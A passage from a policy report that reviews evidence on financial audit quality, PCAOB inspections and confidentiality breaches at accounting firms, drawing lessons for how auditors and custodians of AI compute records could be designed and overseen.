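When Andersen collapsed in 2002, all its clients had to find new auditors, who examined their books afresh. A GAO case study of Andersen found that most of the clients moved to one of the Big Four. The new auditors had a strong incentive to find Andersen's mistakes before anyone could blame them for those mistakes. Journalists and short sellers, investors who profit when a share price falls, were also looking for the next Enron among Andersen's clients.

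In *How Pervasive Is Corporate Fraud?* (2014), Dyck, Morse and Zingales treated this as a natural experiment, in which events happen to sort companies into groups much as a researcher might. They used it to estimate, in four steps, how much fraud normally stays hidden.

1. The share of companies caught committing fraud equals the share committing it multiplied by the chance of being caught. Outsiders can see only the share caught.
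2. Assume that fraud was equally common among Andersen's clients and other companies before the collapse.
3. Assume that the extra scrutiny afterwards exposed every existing fraud at Andersen's former clients.
4. Any difference between the two groups then comes from detection alone, which gives

chance of detection = share of other companies caught ÷ share of former Andersen clients caught

Suppose 100 of every 1,000 companies in each group are committing fraud. Scrutiny exposes all 100 among Andersen's former clients but only 33 among the others. The chance of detection in normal conditions is then 33 ÷ 100, or about a third.

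The final version of the study compared 353 former Andersen clients with 2,404 other companies, all with assets above $750 million. It counted only misconduct that began before the end of November 2001 and came to light by the end of 2003. Managers had committed these frauds before they knew Andersen would fall, so the collapse could not have deterred them.

| Type of misconduct | Estimated chance of detection |
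|---|---|
| Frauds that auditors helped to expose | 29% |
| Restatements, leaving out clerical slips | 34% |
| Securities fraud lawsuits by shareholders | 47% |
| SEC enforcement cases over accounting | 52% |

The top two rows cover the problems a new auditor was most likely to find. Combining them gave the researchers' preferred estimate of 33%, with a 95% confidence interval of 24% to 45%. The 2014 draft estimated a quarter. Based on the final figures, about 10% of large public companies commit securities fraud in an average year. "Fraud" here means alleged fraud, because the companies settled the lawsuits before any court ruled on their managers' intent.

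#### How far to trust the estimate

Most of the argument depends on the assumption that Andersen's clients were no more fraudulent than other companies. If they had committed 50% more fraud, the same ratio of a third would imply that other companies' frauds had a 50% chance of being detected.

Dyck and colleagues defended the assumption with eight measures of misconduct from 1998 to 2000, and Andersen's clients looked no worse on any of them. Four count misconduct that somebody had already caught, so a lenient auditor could have kept those figures low. The other four are more persuasive because they are based on suspicious patterns in the published accounts. Andersen's Houston office may have been an exception, since Krishnan and Visvanathan (2009) found more signs of manipulated earnings there than in the Houston offices of other large firms. But Dyck and colleagues' main estimates changed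 little when they left out particular regions and industries.

The other assumption is that the scrutiny after Enron exposed every fraud at Andersen's former clients. It seems likely to have missed some, because in about a quarter of cases the Andersen partner in charge moved to the new audit firm and kept the client. If it did, the true chance of detection is below a third.

The new auditors might also have made clients restate defensible figures for fear of being sued, and the study would count those restatements as hidden misconduct coming to light. Estimates based on shareholder lawsuits and SEC cases are less open to that objection, and they put the chance of detection higher, at around half. A range of a third to a half is probably safer than the preferred estimate alone.

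#### Who finds the fraud

The estimate covers fraud that anyone exposed, so the share that auditors exposed is smaller still. An earlier paper, *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2009), studied all the reported frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. It concluded that detection relied on a mixture of groups, including employees, journalists and industry regulators, rather than on the obvious candidates of auditors, investors and the SEC. People were more likely to come forward if they had access to information or could earn a reward.

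This is a little unfair to auditors, because the sample excludes frauds that auditors stopped before publication. It is still reason to doubt that an auditor of compute records would discover an unregistered data centre. The electricians who wired the building and the engineers who ran jobs in it would know about it long before an auditor did. A government that paid for compute audits but offered nothing to whistleblowers would be neglecting what may be the better source of information.

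The study also supports bringing in a new examiner from time to time. But Andersen's clients had no warning that they would have to change auditors. A developer that knew its auditor would change in 2030 could tidy its records in 2029. Some of that tidying would be useful, as it may have been in Korea just before assigned auditors arrived, but the developer could also use the time to hide things better.

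### Whether consulting fees spoil audits

Researchers had just begun to test whether auditors' consulting work did any harm when Congress banned much of it in 2002. American companies did not have to publish what they paid their auditors until 2001, when the SEC began requiring them to disclose fees for audits and for other services. Several teams used the new figures to study the question.

*The Relation between Auditors' Fees for Nonaudit Services and Earnings Management* (Frankel, Johnson and Nelson, 2002) studied about 3,000 companies in the first year of disclosure. Companies where non-audit services made up a larger share of the auditor's fees had larger discretionary accruals, the rough sign of manipulation used in the Korean studies. They were also more likely to report profits that just met or slightly beat analysts' forecasts, which can mean that managers adjusted the figures to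 reach the forecast.

Two other teams looked for more direct evidence of compromised auditors and mostly did not find it. DeFond, Raghunandan and Subramanyam (2002), in *Do Non-Audit Service Fees Impair Auditor Independence?*, examined companies in financial distress. An auditor that seriously doubts a company will survive the next year must add a warning, called a going-concern opinion, to its report. Managers hate these warnings because they frighten lenders and customers. If consulting fees made auditors lenient, auditors should have issued fewer warnings to the companies that paid the most, but the researchers found no significant link between the fees and the warnings.

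*Auditor Independence, Non-Audit Services, and Restatements* (Kinney, Palmrose and Scholz, 2004) compared companies that restated their accounts for 1995 to 2000 with similar companies that did not. It used fee records from before public disclosure began, separated by type of service. It found no significant link between restatements and fees for designing financial information systems or for internal audit, two of the services that Congress had banned. Companies that bought more tax advice from their auditors restated less often, perhaps because the tax staff learned things that helped the audit. Only fees for unspecified services showed some link with more restatements.

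#### Why the studies disagree

The studies disagree partly because they measured different things. Discretionary accruals can reveal small distortions that never lead to a restatement, but they also reflect ordinary business changes. A company in the middle of a merger has unusual accruals and also buys a lot of advice, so the two would rise together even if its auditor were perfectly strict. Going-concern opinions are a more direct measure of the auditor's behavior because the auditor decides whether to issue them. But an auditor who gives no warning before a bankruptcy is an obvious target for lawsuits, and the fear of being sued may outweigh consulting fees in those cases even if it doesn't in less visible disputes. A restatement is good evidence that the original accounts were wrong, but most bad accounts may never lead to one.

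How researchers measure fees also matters. Suppose a small company pays its auditor $50,000 for the audit and $100,000 for other work, while a very large one pays $20 million and $10 million. Other work makes up two-thirds of the small company's fees and only a third of the large one's, but a partner would be more afraid of losing the large company. In DeAngelo's terms, pressure on the auditor depends on how much profit the client brings, which the share of non-audit fees does not measure.

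*Do Nonaudit Services Compromise Auditor Independence?* (Ashbaugh, LaFond and Mayhew, 2003) re-examined the first study and found that its results depended on choices of this kind. After adjusting accruals for each company's performance, it found no systematic evidence that consulting had compromised auditors' independence.

Together, the studies make it unlikely that consulting corrupted the average audit much. They don't show whether it corrupted audits at a small number of companies, since a few cases like Enron would barely change an average across thousands. Barring a compute auditor from selling other services to AI developers would still be an easy precaution, but there is little reason to expect the ban alone to improve the checking much.

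American data also cannot show whether the audit fee itself distorts an auditor's judgement, because every listed company pays its own auditor, which leaves no comparison group.

### Whether public inspection helped

The PCAOB's inspections are easier to study because they began at different times for different firms and never reached some foreign auditors at all.

#### Investors' response to profits

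Gipper, Leuz and Maffett (2015), in *Public Audit Oversight and Reporting Credibility*, asked whether investors trusted company accounts more after inspections began. A company's share price usually rises when it reports higher profits than analysts expected, but it should rise less if investors think the figure may be wrong. The researchers therefore measured how far the price moved over three days for a given gap between reported and expected profits, after allowing for movements in the wider market. Accountants call this the earnings response coefficient.

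The PCAOB did limited inspections of the Big Four in 2003 and began full inspections of large firms in 2004. The researchers' comparison group was foreign companies whose shares also traded in the United States but whose auditors the PCAOB had not yet inspected. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a given surprise moved share prices by 2% in both groups before the inspections. Afterwards, the same surprise moved prices by 2.4% at companies with inspected auditors and by 2% at the others. The estimated effect of inspection would be the extra 0.4 percentage points, a fifth of the original response.

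The estimated increase was almost 20%. Other changes in those years, including other parts of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, could also have caused an increase, so Gipper and colleagues checked for this in several ways. The increase was stronger among companies exempt from the Act's new audits of internal controls, and Andersen's former clients did not account for it. The team also found an increase among clients of small audit firms. The PCAOB spread these firms' first inspections over three years, so the team could compare American companies whose auditors had been inspected with American companies whose auditors were still waiting.

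The result is good evidence that inspection changed what investors believed, but it does not show that those beliefs were correct. Gipper and Leuz held advisory or research posts at the PCAOB, although the PCAOB did not fund the study. The researchers did not try to weigh the benefits of inspections against their cost.

#### Auditors beyond the inspectors' reach

Some foreign governments barred American inspectors, so the PCAOB could inspect the auditors of only some foreign companies registered with the SEC. In *Does PCAOB inspection access improve audit quality?*, Lamoreaux (2016) compared these companies with those whose auditors the PCAOB could not inspect. Auditors open to inspection issued more going-concern opinions and more often reported serious weaknesses in companies' controls, and their clients showed fewer signs of manipulated earnings. The two groups showed no observable difference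 before the inspection programme began.

Countries that bar inspectors may differ from others in ways that also affect auditing, and more warnings are an improvement only if the companies deserved them. But the two groups showed no earlier difference, which makes it harder to attribute the result to national habits. The result also held in countries with their own audit regulator, so American inspections apparently added something to local supervision.

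The benefit seems to spread within an audit firm. *Does the PCAOB international inspection program improve audit quality for non-US-listed foreign clients?* (Fung, Raman and Zhu, 2017) covers companies in 55 countries that had no American listing, but whose auditors were registered with the PCAOB because of other clients. Audits of these companies improved after the auditor's first inspection, even though the PCAOB had no authority over them. The auditors in Gujarat responded to repeat measurements in much the same way.

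Access would be a serious problem for compute records too. A developer could train a model in a country that did not admit foreign inspectors, and the data centre's records would then resemble the accounts in Lamoreaux's uninspected group. An agreement between governments to share records would be much less useful without a right to inspect the organisation that checked them.

#### Audits of internal controls

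Since 2004, auditors of larger American companies have also had to give an opinion on the companies' internal controls, the procedures that are supposed to prevent errors in their accounts. *Do PCAOB Inspections Improve the Quality of Internal Control Audits?* (DeFond and Lennox, 2017) tested whether criticism from inspectors improved this work. It might not have, because correcting weak audits costs money, and an auditor who raises fees and issues more adverse opinions is more likely to lose the client. Inspectors also do not choose audits at random, so the faults they find may not be typical of the firm.

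The researchers followed audit firms over time. After inspectors reported more deficiencies in a firm's control audits, the firm issued more adverse opinions on its clients' controls. It issued more of them to companies whose accounts later proved wrong, which suggests its auditors were finding real problems and not just protecting themselves. Audit fees also rose.

This result comes closest to showing how inspection works, because it connects a specific criticism to a change in the same kind of audit. It also suggests that client pressure is strong but not decisive, because auditors gave more bad news to the companies that paid them when a regulator was reading their files.

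### What inspectors find

The PCAOB's best-known statistic is the Part I.A deficiency rate, named after a section of its reports. It is the share of inspected audits in which inspectors judged that the firm signed its opinion without enough evidence to support it.

| Inspection year | All inspected firms | Big Four |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 29% | 12% |
| 2021 | 34% | 16% |
| 2022 | 40% | 26% |
| 2023 | 46% | 26% |
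| 2024 | 39% | 20% |
| 2025 | – | 8% |

Thomson Reuters' *Audit deficiency rate drops in 2024 in sign of improvement* (2025) gives the early figures for all firms, and its *Preliminary inspection results show improvement for large audit firms this year* (2025) gives those for the Big Four. The table has no overall rate for 2025 because the results the PCAOB published in August 2026 covered only the six largest firms.

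Small firms pull the overall rate up. In 2024 the rate was 61% among firms that the PCAOB inspects every three years and that are outside the global networks, according to the PCAOB's *Staff Update on 2024 Inspection Activities* (2025). The Big Four audit about 80% of the American stock market by value, so their rate better reflects the audits that most investors' money depends on. Rates vary widely even among large firms. According to Ho and Flook's *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results* (2026), inspectors in 2025 faulted three of 64 audits at both Deloitte and EY, six at PwC and eight at KPMG, but ten of 29 at BDO and nine of 27 at Grant Thornton, the next two firms by size. Auditors of brokerage firms did worse still, with faults in 66% of the audits inspected in 2025, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults,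 Watchdog Says* (2026).

#### What a deficiency means

A deficiency is a fault in the auditor's work and not necessarily in the company's accounts, so a rate of 39% does not mean that 39% of accounts were wrong. Inspectors can criticise a poor audit of a company whose figures are accurate, as Aobdia notes in a comparison of inspection findings with academic measures of audit quality. They usually cannot tell whether the figures are accurate, because they see the auditor's file and the company's public documents but have no access to its books or managers.

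Few of the deficient audits that inspectors found at KPMG led to a correction. *2025 Inspection KPMG LLP* (PCAOB, 2026) lists 15 deficient audits in 2023 and 13 in 2024, and in each year one company later corrected a misstatement. The inspectors found eight deficient audits in 2025, none of them in the PCAOB's most serious category, where a fault leads to a restatement or the auditor has to withdraw or revise its opinion on the company's controls.

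The other deficiencies still matter, because investors pay for assurance and the auditors in these cases had not done the work needed to provide it. An inspector of compute records might find that an auditor had accepted a developer's utilisation figure without testing it. The declared total could still be correct, but the regulator would have no more reason to believe it than before the audit.

#### Why the sample is not random

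Inspectors focus on audits that are more likely to have problems. Of the 64 KPMG audits they reviewed in 2025, they chose 48 because of the risks involved and 12 at random, and a specialist team picked the other four to examine particular topics. Inspectors read only part of each audit, usually the most difficult part. The deficiency rate they find therefore probably overstates how often ordinary audits are deficient.

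KPMG's figures give a rough idea of the difference. From 2023 to 2025, inspectors found deficiencies in 31 of 139 audits chosen for risk (22%) and in five of 47 chosen in other ways (11%). In 2025, they found none in the 12 audits chosen at random. That is encouraging, but the sample is small. If 22% of all KPMG's audits had been deficient, a random sample of 12 would still have had no deficient audits about one time in 20.

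The PCAOB also warns against comparing its inspection results between years or firms, because it changes the mix of audits and topics it inspects. A regulator of compute records could avoid some of this confusion by choosing a fixed share of its inspections at random and publishing those results separately.

#### The sudden improvement in 2025

The Big Four's rate fell by more than half in a single year. EY's fell from 28% to 5%, which the firm attributed to a $1 billion investment in technology and staff. George Kramer, a lawyer who worked for the PCAOB for 12 years, is sceptical. In CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026), he calculates that random variation would produce a fall as large as the Big Four's about once in 14,000 times. If the earlier trend had continued, the Big Four's rate would have been between 14% and 17%.

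Kramer suspects that the PCAOB's new board, or the SEC above it, may have removed findings that the inspectors had proposed. Firms can challenge a draft report in private before publication. The four reports have dates spread over nine weeks, whereas the previous year's reports all had the same date. The PCAOB also did not publish an analysis of the improvement, although it had published one for the smaller improvement in 2024. Kramer concedes that this is speculation about a confidential process.

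His calculation makes luck an unlikely explanation, but it cannot separate better audits from easier selections or more lenient inspectors. Some of the improvement is probably real, because rates at all four firms had already fallen in 2024, which PCAOB staff linked to more in-person work, better training and closer supervision. Results elsewhere give the sceptics some support. In a survey by the International Forum of Independent Audit Regulators, regulators around the world reported slightly more audits with findings in 2025 than in 2024, according to Accounting Today's *IFIAR sees global uptick in audit inspection problems*. Those regulators inspect the same global networks' member firms in other countries, though they use different methods.

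The dispute shows that a deficiency rate is hard to interpret when the regulator keeps its draft findings secret. The rate can fall because auditors have improved or because the regulator has stopped looking, and outsiders cannot tell which. If a government published error rates for compute audits, it could let an independent body compare the draft findings with the final ones.

### Too few training runs for statistics

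Researchers needed data on thousands of companies to reach even these uncertain conclusions. Compute auditors might check only a handful of very large training runs each year. If an inspector examined eight runs and found no errors, they could say with 95% confidence only that the true error rate was below about 31%. Share prices would not react to declared FLOP totals as they do to reported profits, and undeclared runs would be missing from the data, just as undiscovered fraud is. A regulator would learn more by testing the auditors directly, for instance by giving them records with planted errors and counting how many they found.

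The figures on company audits are even less useful for assessing how records are kept and released. The less serious findings in KPMG's 2025 inspection report include faults in how the firm retained audit documents. But checking that a file is complete does not test whether somebody has copied it, and a stolen file would not show up in restatements, going-concern opinions or deficiency rates.

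## How accounting firms have handled confidential information and records

Most of what outsiders know about how accounting firms handle confidential information comes from enforcement orders, court filings and parliamentary inquiries into failures. Andersen's shredding is the most famous case, but several later ones involved work closer to that of a custodian of compute records. Only one of these later cases involved hackers, and in most of them people with permission to see confidential information passed it to colleagues who could use it to win business or impress a regulator.

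### The PCAOB's stolen inspection lists

The PCAOB keeps secret which audits it will inspect until it notifies the firm, because a firm that knew earlier could tidy those files and neglect the rest. Senior staff at KPMG in the United States obtained lists of the audits chosen for inspection in 2015, 2016 and 2017. The SEC's *Order Instituting Public Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2019) gives the fullest account, and KPMG admitted the facts in it.

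In its 2013 inspections, the PCAOB found deficiencies in 23 of 50 KPMG audits (46%), up from 34% the year before. In 2015 KPMG hired Brian Sweet from the PCAOB team that inspected it. He brought a personal hard drive containing the list of KPMG audits to be inspected that year, the criteria for selecting them and the topics the inspectors would examine. Sweet later testified that David Middendorf, a senior partner responsible for audit quality, told him to remember where his paycheck came from.

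Another PCAOB inspector, Cynthia Holder, sent Sweet confidential documents while he was pressing KPMG to hire her. After she moved to KPMG, her friend Jeffrey Wada, who was still at the PCAOB and had just missed a promotion, gave her the lists for 2016 and 2017. POGO's *How Accountants Took Washington's Revolving Door to a Criminal Extreme* describes a pattern of PCAOB employees seeking jobs at KPMG and disclosing the regulator's confidential information.

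In March 2016 Wada phoned Holder and read out the names of 13 KPMG clients. KPMG had already signed its opinions on their accounts but was still within the 45 days auditors then had to close their files. Sweet, Holder and other specialists reviewed the papers for seven banks and suggested changes, which the audit teams could accept or reject. A partner disguised the review as routine work on 35 banks.

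That year the inspectors had no criticism of how KPMG had tested banks' general provisions for bad loans, which had often been a weak point. They marked two of the doctored audits as examples of especially good work. After the scheme was exposed, the PCAOB inspected the audits of ten other banks as replacements and found deficiencies in six. The comparison is rough because the banks were different, but it suggests that a few weeks of editing can hide a great deal from a competent inspector.

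Locking the audit files before KPMG obtained the list might have prevented this. KPMG also had the list in 2015, but by the time Sweet handed it over, the firm had locked the files for all but two of the audits, and no one appears to have changed them. The leak still did harm, because KPMG used the list to coach partners on how to answer the inspectors' questions.

The scheme ended in February 2017, when Sweet warned a partner about a coming inspection and the partner suspected that the firm had inside information. Her concerns reached KPMG's management, which told the PCAOB. In 2019 KPMG paid a $50 million penalty, which also covered widespread cheating on training exams. The firm now locks electronic files within two business days of issuing a report.

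In this case the information leaked from the regulator. A government agency that kept compute records would face the same risk, since AI developers and accounting firms could offer its examiners better-paid jobs. Sweet also gave a KPMG partner the PCAOB's confidential criticisms of a competitor's audit of a Spanish bank, to help KPMG pitch for the audit of a different one.

#### Deloitte's altered files in Brazil

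Deloitte's Brazilian firm went further than KPMG. The PCAOB found that partners and staff there had altered working papers before a 2012 inspection and later given false evidence to investigators. The firm had also issued audit reports that it knew to be false, including one on the airline Gol. In December 2016 the firm paid $8 million, the PCAOB's largest penalty at the time, and the PCAOB punished 12 of the firm's former partners and employees.

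The alterations in both cases made the files look better, so a check for missing documents would not have caught them. To detect them, an inspector would need a hash of each file, stored outside the firm on the day the auditor signed the opinion.

### Whether a regulator's secrets are property

Prosecutors charged six people over the KPMG scheme. Four pleaded guilty, and Middendorf and Wada went to trial in 2019. The jury acquitted both of conspiring to defraud the SEC but convicted them of wire fraud, which requires a scheme to obtain money or property. The judge sentenced Middendorf to a year and a day in prison and Wada to nine months, and both stayed free while they appealed.

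The appeal depended on whether an inspection list is property. The trial judge had thought it was, because the PCAOB spent time and resources making it. In 2022, however, the appeals court in New York decided *United States v. Blaszczak*, a case about people who had obtained a federal health agency's plans for new rules. The court held that the plans were not the agency's property. *Blaszczak II*, by the law firm Akin Gump, quotes the Justice Department's test, under which such information "typically must have economic value in the hands of the relevant government entity" to count as property.

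In a July 2023 filing with the United States Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit (*Motion Information Statement*), the prosecutors conceded that the PCAOB's lists failed this test because they had value only for regulating. The law firm King & Spalding reports that the court sent the cases back for dismissal that December. The court did not have to decide whether the lists were property.

The other convictions were also vacated. The trial judge vacated Holder's in March 2024, after she had served eight months in prison, according to Bloomberg Government's *One-time PCAOB, KPMG Exec Gets Her Fraud Convictions Thrown Out* (2024), and those of Sweet and two former KPMG partners, David Britt and Thomas Whittle, had been vacated before then. Separately from the criminal cases, the SEC barred Britt and Whittle indefinitely from practising before it as accountants, Compliance Week reported in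 2021.

The distinction would leave some compute records less protected than others. A developer's technical secrets have commercial value, and the Supreme Court has treated confidential business information as property since 1987, so somebody who stole a training recipe from a custodian could still face a fraud charge. A regulator's own information, such as the list of data centres due for a surprise visit and any suspicions about undeclared runs, has weaker protection. A law creating a custodian could make it a crime to disclose or use such information, whether or not it counts as property.

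### PwC and Australia's tax plans

From 2013 the Australian Treasury consulted outside experts in confidence about laws to stop multinational companies from avoiding tax. One was Peter Collins, PwC Australia's head of international tax. In December 2013 he and several other partners signed personal undertakings not to disclose what they learned in one of the consultation groups, according to PwC Australia's statement of facts.

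Collins passed the information to PwC partners and staff anyway, and the Tax Practitioners Board (2023), which regulates Australian tax advisers, found that these disclosures were unauthorised. The Australian Senate committee report *PwC* (2023) noted that he had signed several confidentiality agreements. According to the trade publication REB's *PwC partners held no regard for their obligation to confidentiality*, the committee accused him and other partners of wanting to "aggressively monetise" the government's information, and said that their conduct had put A$180 million of tax a year at risk. PwC's clients were the companies the new laws were aimed at, so advance knowledge was valuable to the firm.

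The public did not find out for years. The tax office shared what it knew with the federal police, but in about March 2019 the two agencies decided there was too little evidence for a formal investigation, according to the Australian Senate's *Timeline of events relevant to the committee's inquiry into the PwC matter*. The tax office referred Collins to the Tax Practitioners Board in July 2020, and the board published its reasons in January 2023. In a second report, the Senate committee examined how the firm had covered up the breach and failed to report it.

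The formal penalties were light. The board cancelled Collins's registration, banned him from registering again for two years, and ordered PwC to report to it regularly. Publicity did PwC more damage. In May 2023 the Treasury announced that it had referred the matter to the federal police, according to its *FOI 3414* (2023). InDaily Queensland's *The world 'deserves the truth' behind PwC scandal* (2024) reported that in July 2023 the firm named eight partners, including its former chief executive, and let them go for professional or governance breaches. PwC also sold its government consulting business for one Australian dollar. Ravlic's *De Cure and the TPB wrap up work on the PwC tax* (2025) reported that the board finished the last of nine further cases in October 2025.

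This supports the economists' argument that a firm can lose far more in clients than in fines. But the losses came years after the leak, when some of the people responsible might already have left. DeAngelo's calculation deters partners from using confidential information only if they expect to still be at the firm when this comes out.

The Treasury gave the plans to someone whose ordinary job was to sell advice on the same subject. It relied on signed promises and had no technical means of tracking the plans. If an accounting firm held compute records, the people who examined them would have to be barred from advising AI developers, chipmakers or investors in either. This ban would be wider than the one in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which covers only the auditor's own clients.

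### KPMG Australia and its clients' papers

The most recent large case concerns ordinary corporate secrets. In March 2026 an Australian senator aired a whistleblower's allegation that KPMG Australia had used confidential board papers from Lendlease, a property company it audited, to help it bid for the audits of Westpac, a bank, and Dexus, another property company. Accounting Times' *KPMG legally advised that no further action was needed* quotes an admission in papers from the firm's earlier inquiries that Lendlease's criteria for assessing auditors "should not have been shared on screen (or at all)" with the Westpac team.

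In June the firm's chairman admitted to a parliamentary committee that staff had also shared sensitive information about Optus, a telecoms company, with a team bidding to audit its rival Telstra. He said the information had moved "through an ethical divider", an internal barrier meant to stop teams from sharing it, according to Claims Journal's *PMG Australia Scandal Widens After It Confirms Optus Data Was Also Misused* (2026). Deloitte won the Telstra audit. There is no sign that KPMG gave the Optus material to Telstra.

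Some staff do not seem to have taken the barriers seriously. *Resigning KPMG GC appeals to 'benefit of hindsight' during interview scrutiny* (Tse, 2026) reports that the committee looked into a remark that "there is no such thing as a Chinese wall", the older name for such a barrier. *How the KPMG inquiry tested surprising photo evidence* (Santhebennur, 2026) describes how a former partner photographed confidential documents and later tried to play this down. A phone camera gets around most controls on copying files, so a custodian would have to control what people carried into the room.

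#### Three inquiries that missed it

KPMG's investigations of itself are as relevant to custody as the leaks. The whistleblower first complained inside the firm in 2024, and an internal investigation did not substantiate the allegations. The law firm Ashurst reviewed that investigation in mid-2025 and supported it, but said Ashurst had "not independently verified" KPMG's account. Another law firm, Allens, then did its own review and reported in December 2025 that the allegations were unsubstantiated or lacked enough evidence. That review relied mainly on interviews with senior partners, according to People Matters' *What the KPMG Australia scandal reveals about leadership, culture and corporate accountability*.

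Allens later found new evidence, including the Optus leak. In May 2026 KPMG Australia conceded in its *Investigation into whistleblower allegations* (2026) that its earlier inquiries had fallen short. Its chief executive, Andrew Yates, and its head of audit resigned. The firm had already penalised three partners internally over the sharing of client documents.

The owners of the information were among the last to learn of the allegations. KPMG told Lendlease in May 2025, a year after the complaint. Yates said he had not told Optus at all. Lendlease decided to replace KPMG after nearly 70 years as a client.

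Australia's corporate regulator could do less than its American counterparts. Sarah Court (2026), in *Parliamentary Joint Committee on Corporations and Financial Services, Ethics and Accountability*, told the committee that the regulator could investigate individual auditors over the conduct of an audit but had very limited power over the firms. The regulator opened formal investigations into the Lendlease and Optus matters. Court also said claims of legal privilege regularly delayed its work. A contract for holding compute records could address some of these problems in advance by requiring the custodian to hand over its access logs on request and to tell a developer within days if it suspects the developer's records have leaked.

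The affair led to further changes at KPMG. In July the firm stopped taking new work from Australian state governments and dismissed another partner, according to Accounting Today's *KPMG stops new Australia state government work, sacks partner* (2026). By October it had a new confidentiality policy and its first independent chair, and had agreed to continue its pause in bidding for new federal work, according to KPMG Australia's *Updated Action Plan* (2026).

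### An intruder in Deloitte's email

In September 2017 The Guardian reported that hackers had broken into Deloitte's global email system through an administrator's account that required only a password. Deloitte had discovered the attack that March, but the hackers may have had access since the previous autumn. The firm said the attack had affected very few clients. The newspaper's sources later said the compromised server held emails from about 350 clients, including American government departments.

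Deloitte sold cybersecurity advice to other companies, so a lack of expertise does not explain its breach. A large accounting firm has hundreds of thousands of employees in many countries, all of whom need email and shared files, and a single neglected account can be enough to let an attacker in. A custodian could keep compute records on a separate system with a few dozen users, which would be harder to break into, but the accounting firm's size and existing network would then add little to the records' security.

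### Mazars and the crypto exchanges

Mazars, an international accounting firm smaller than the Big Four, leaked nothing but ran into trouble over how the public understood what it released. After the crypto exchange FTX collapsed in November 2022 owing its customers billions of dollars, other exchanges wanted to show that they still had their customers' money. Several hired Mazars to report on their reserves.

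The largest was Binance. Mazars compared the bitcoin that Binance controlled at one moment in November with the bitcoin it owed its customers. Mazars found that Binance had enough to cover 97% of the debt, or 101% after allowing for bitcoin it had lent to customers against other assets. Some people took this for an audit. In mid-December Mazars stopped doing such work for crypto companies, citing concern about how the public understood the reports, and removed the reports from the web.

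Mazars had performed agreed-upon procedures, in which the client and the accountant settle on a list of tests and the accountant reports the results without giving an opinion on what they mean. In an audit, the auditor decides which tests are needed to support an opinion on the accounts as a whole. In March 2023 the PCAOB warned in an investor advisory that reserve reports are not audits and give no meaningful assurance. It noted that they may leave out some of a company's debts, that the assets may be borrowed, and that a report on one day doesn't show the company's position on the next. The PCAOB doesn't inspect this work.

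Suppose an exchange owes its customers $1 billion but has only $800 million. It borrows $200 million for a day, and the accountant correctly reports that reserves equal 100% of customer balances. The next day the exchange repays the loan and is $200 million short again.

A report on compute could mislead people in the same way. An accountant might compare a developer's list of 40,000 chips with the machines in a data hall and report that every serial number matched. The developer could then announce that an accounting firm had checked its compute, although nobody had looked for other chips or asked what the listed ones had been doing. To prevent this, a regulator could set the tests itself and require the report to state prominently what the accountant did not check.

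### Safeguards that would have helped

Most of the safeguards below are ordinary, and some of the firms involved adopted them afterwards.

| Failure | Safeguard most likely to have stopped it | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| PCAOB lists reach KPMG | Choose audits at random shortly before each visit, so that no list exists to steal | An inspector could still warn a friend on the day |
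| KPMG and Deloitte Brazil alter files | Lock the file when the auditor signs, and lodge a hash elsewhere | The auditor could falsify papers before signing |
| PwC uses tax plans | Bar anyone who receives the secrets from selling related advice | A recipient could still talk to colleagues |
| KPMG Australia uses clients' papers | Restrict files to named staff, log every access and send the logs to an outsider | Staff could photograph a screen or repeat what they had read |
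| Hackers read Deloitte's email | Require a second login step and keep sensitive records off general email | A skilled attacker could find another way in |
| Readers mistake Mazars's reports for audits | Let a regulator set the tests and the wording | Headlines could still drop the caveats |

The PCAOB learns less from inspecting audits picked at random than from inspecting those it has reason to suspect. It could combine the two methods by picking at random from a longer list of risky audits, so that anyone who stole the list would have far more files to alter.

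Access logs matter because people inside the firms caused most of the damage, and encryption doesn't stop someone who has a key. A log may not stop them either, but Lendlease could have used one to find out who had opened its papers without relying on the memories of senior partners.

### Secrets that stayed secret

Accounting firms also hold much confidential information that is not known to have leaked. For example, EY has for years audited Alphabet, Amazon and Meta, which compete with one another in advertising and AI. Its auditors see unpublished results and contracts at all three, and no leak from one client's audit team to another's has become public.

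Royalty audits resemble the work a compute custodian would do. A patent owner often earns a fee on each unit a licensee sells, but the licensee may not want the owner to see its customers and prices. Many licences therefore let an independent accountant inspect the sales records and tell the owner only whether the payments were correct and the size of any shortfall. A compute custodian could likewise tell a regulator whether a training run exceeded a threshold without handing over the logs.

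PwC and its predecessor have counted the votes for the Academy Awards since 1935, and no leak of the winners by the firm has ever come to light. Only a few people know the results, and they need to keep them secret for just a few days. The firm's best-known failure at the awards came when it released the results in 2017. A PwC partner handed the presenters of the best picture award a duplicate envelope for a different prize, and they announced the wrong film. The mistake was possible because the firm used a second set of envelopes as a precaution.

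### Leaks without a denominator

These cases don't show how often accounting firms leak confidential information, because nobody publishes the number of confidential jobs the firms do and nobody knows how many leaks go unnoticed. Suppose, with invented figures, that the firms handled two million such jobs and five leaks became public. The visible rate would be one leak per 400,000 jobs. If only one leak in 200 became public, the true rate would be one per 2,000.

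The Australian cases suggest that many leaks stay hidden. KPMG's came out because a whistleblower persisted through three unsuccessful inquiries, and PwC's took most of a decade to become public. Santhebennur (2026), in *Top 5 takeaways from ASIC hearing into KPMG*, mentions a review of more than 550 misconduct complaints. But the number of complaints to regulators doesn't show how common leaks are, because a complaint doesn't prove a leak and many victims never learn that one occurred.

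A history without leaks is also weaker evidence of security than it looks. Even after 90 Academy Awards ceremonies without a leak, the annual risk of one could be as high as 3.3% (the upper limit at 95% confidence). At that rate, a custodian would have a 28% chance of at least one leak in ten years. The true risk could be far lower, but compute records would attract better-equipped thieves than a list of film prizes does, and would have to stay secret for much longer.

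## The audit regulator's own record, 2003 to 2026

A regulator of compute-record custodians would be of little use unless it stayed independent of both the custodians and the AI developers. Congress tried to protect the PCAOB from both accountants and politicians. Public companies pay for it, so audit firms cannot cut off its funding as they once cut off the Public Oversight Board's. Its five members serve staggered five-year terms, and the original Act let the SEC dismiss a member early only for serious failings. Under those rules, an SEC chair who disliked the board should have had to wait about three years to appoint a majority.

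The funding rule is still in force. Board members' protection from dismissal ended in 2010, and each of the SEC's last three permanent chairs has replaced most or all of the board.

### The Supreme Court case of 2010

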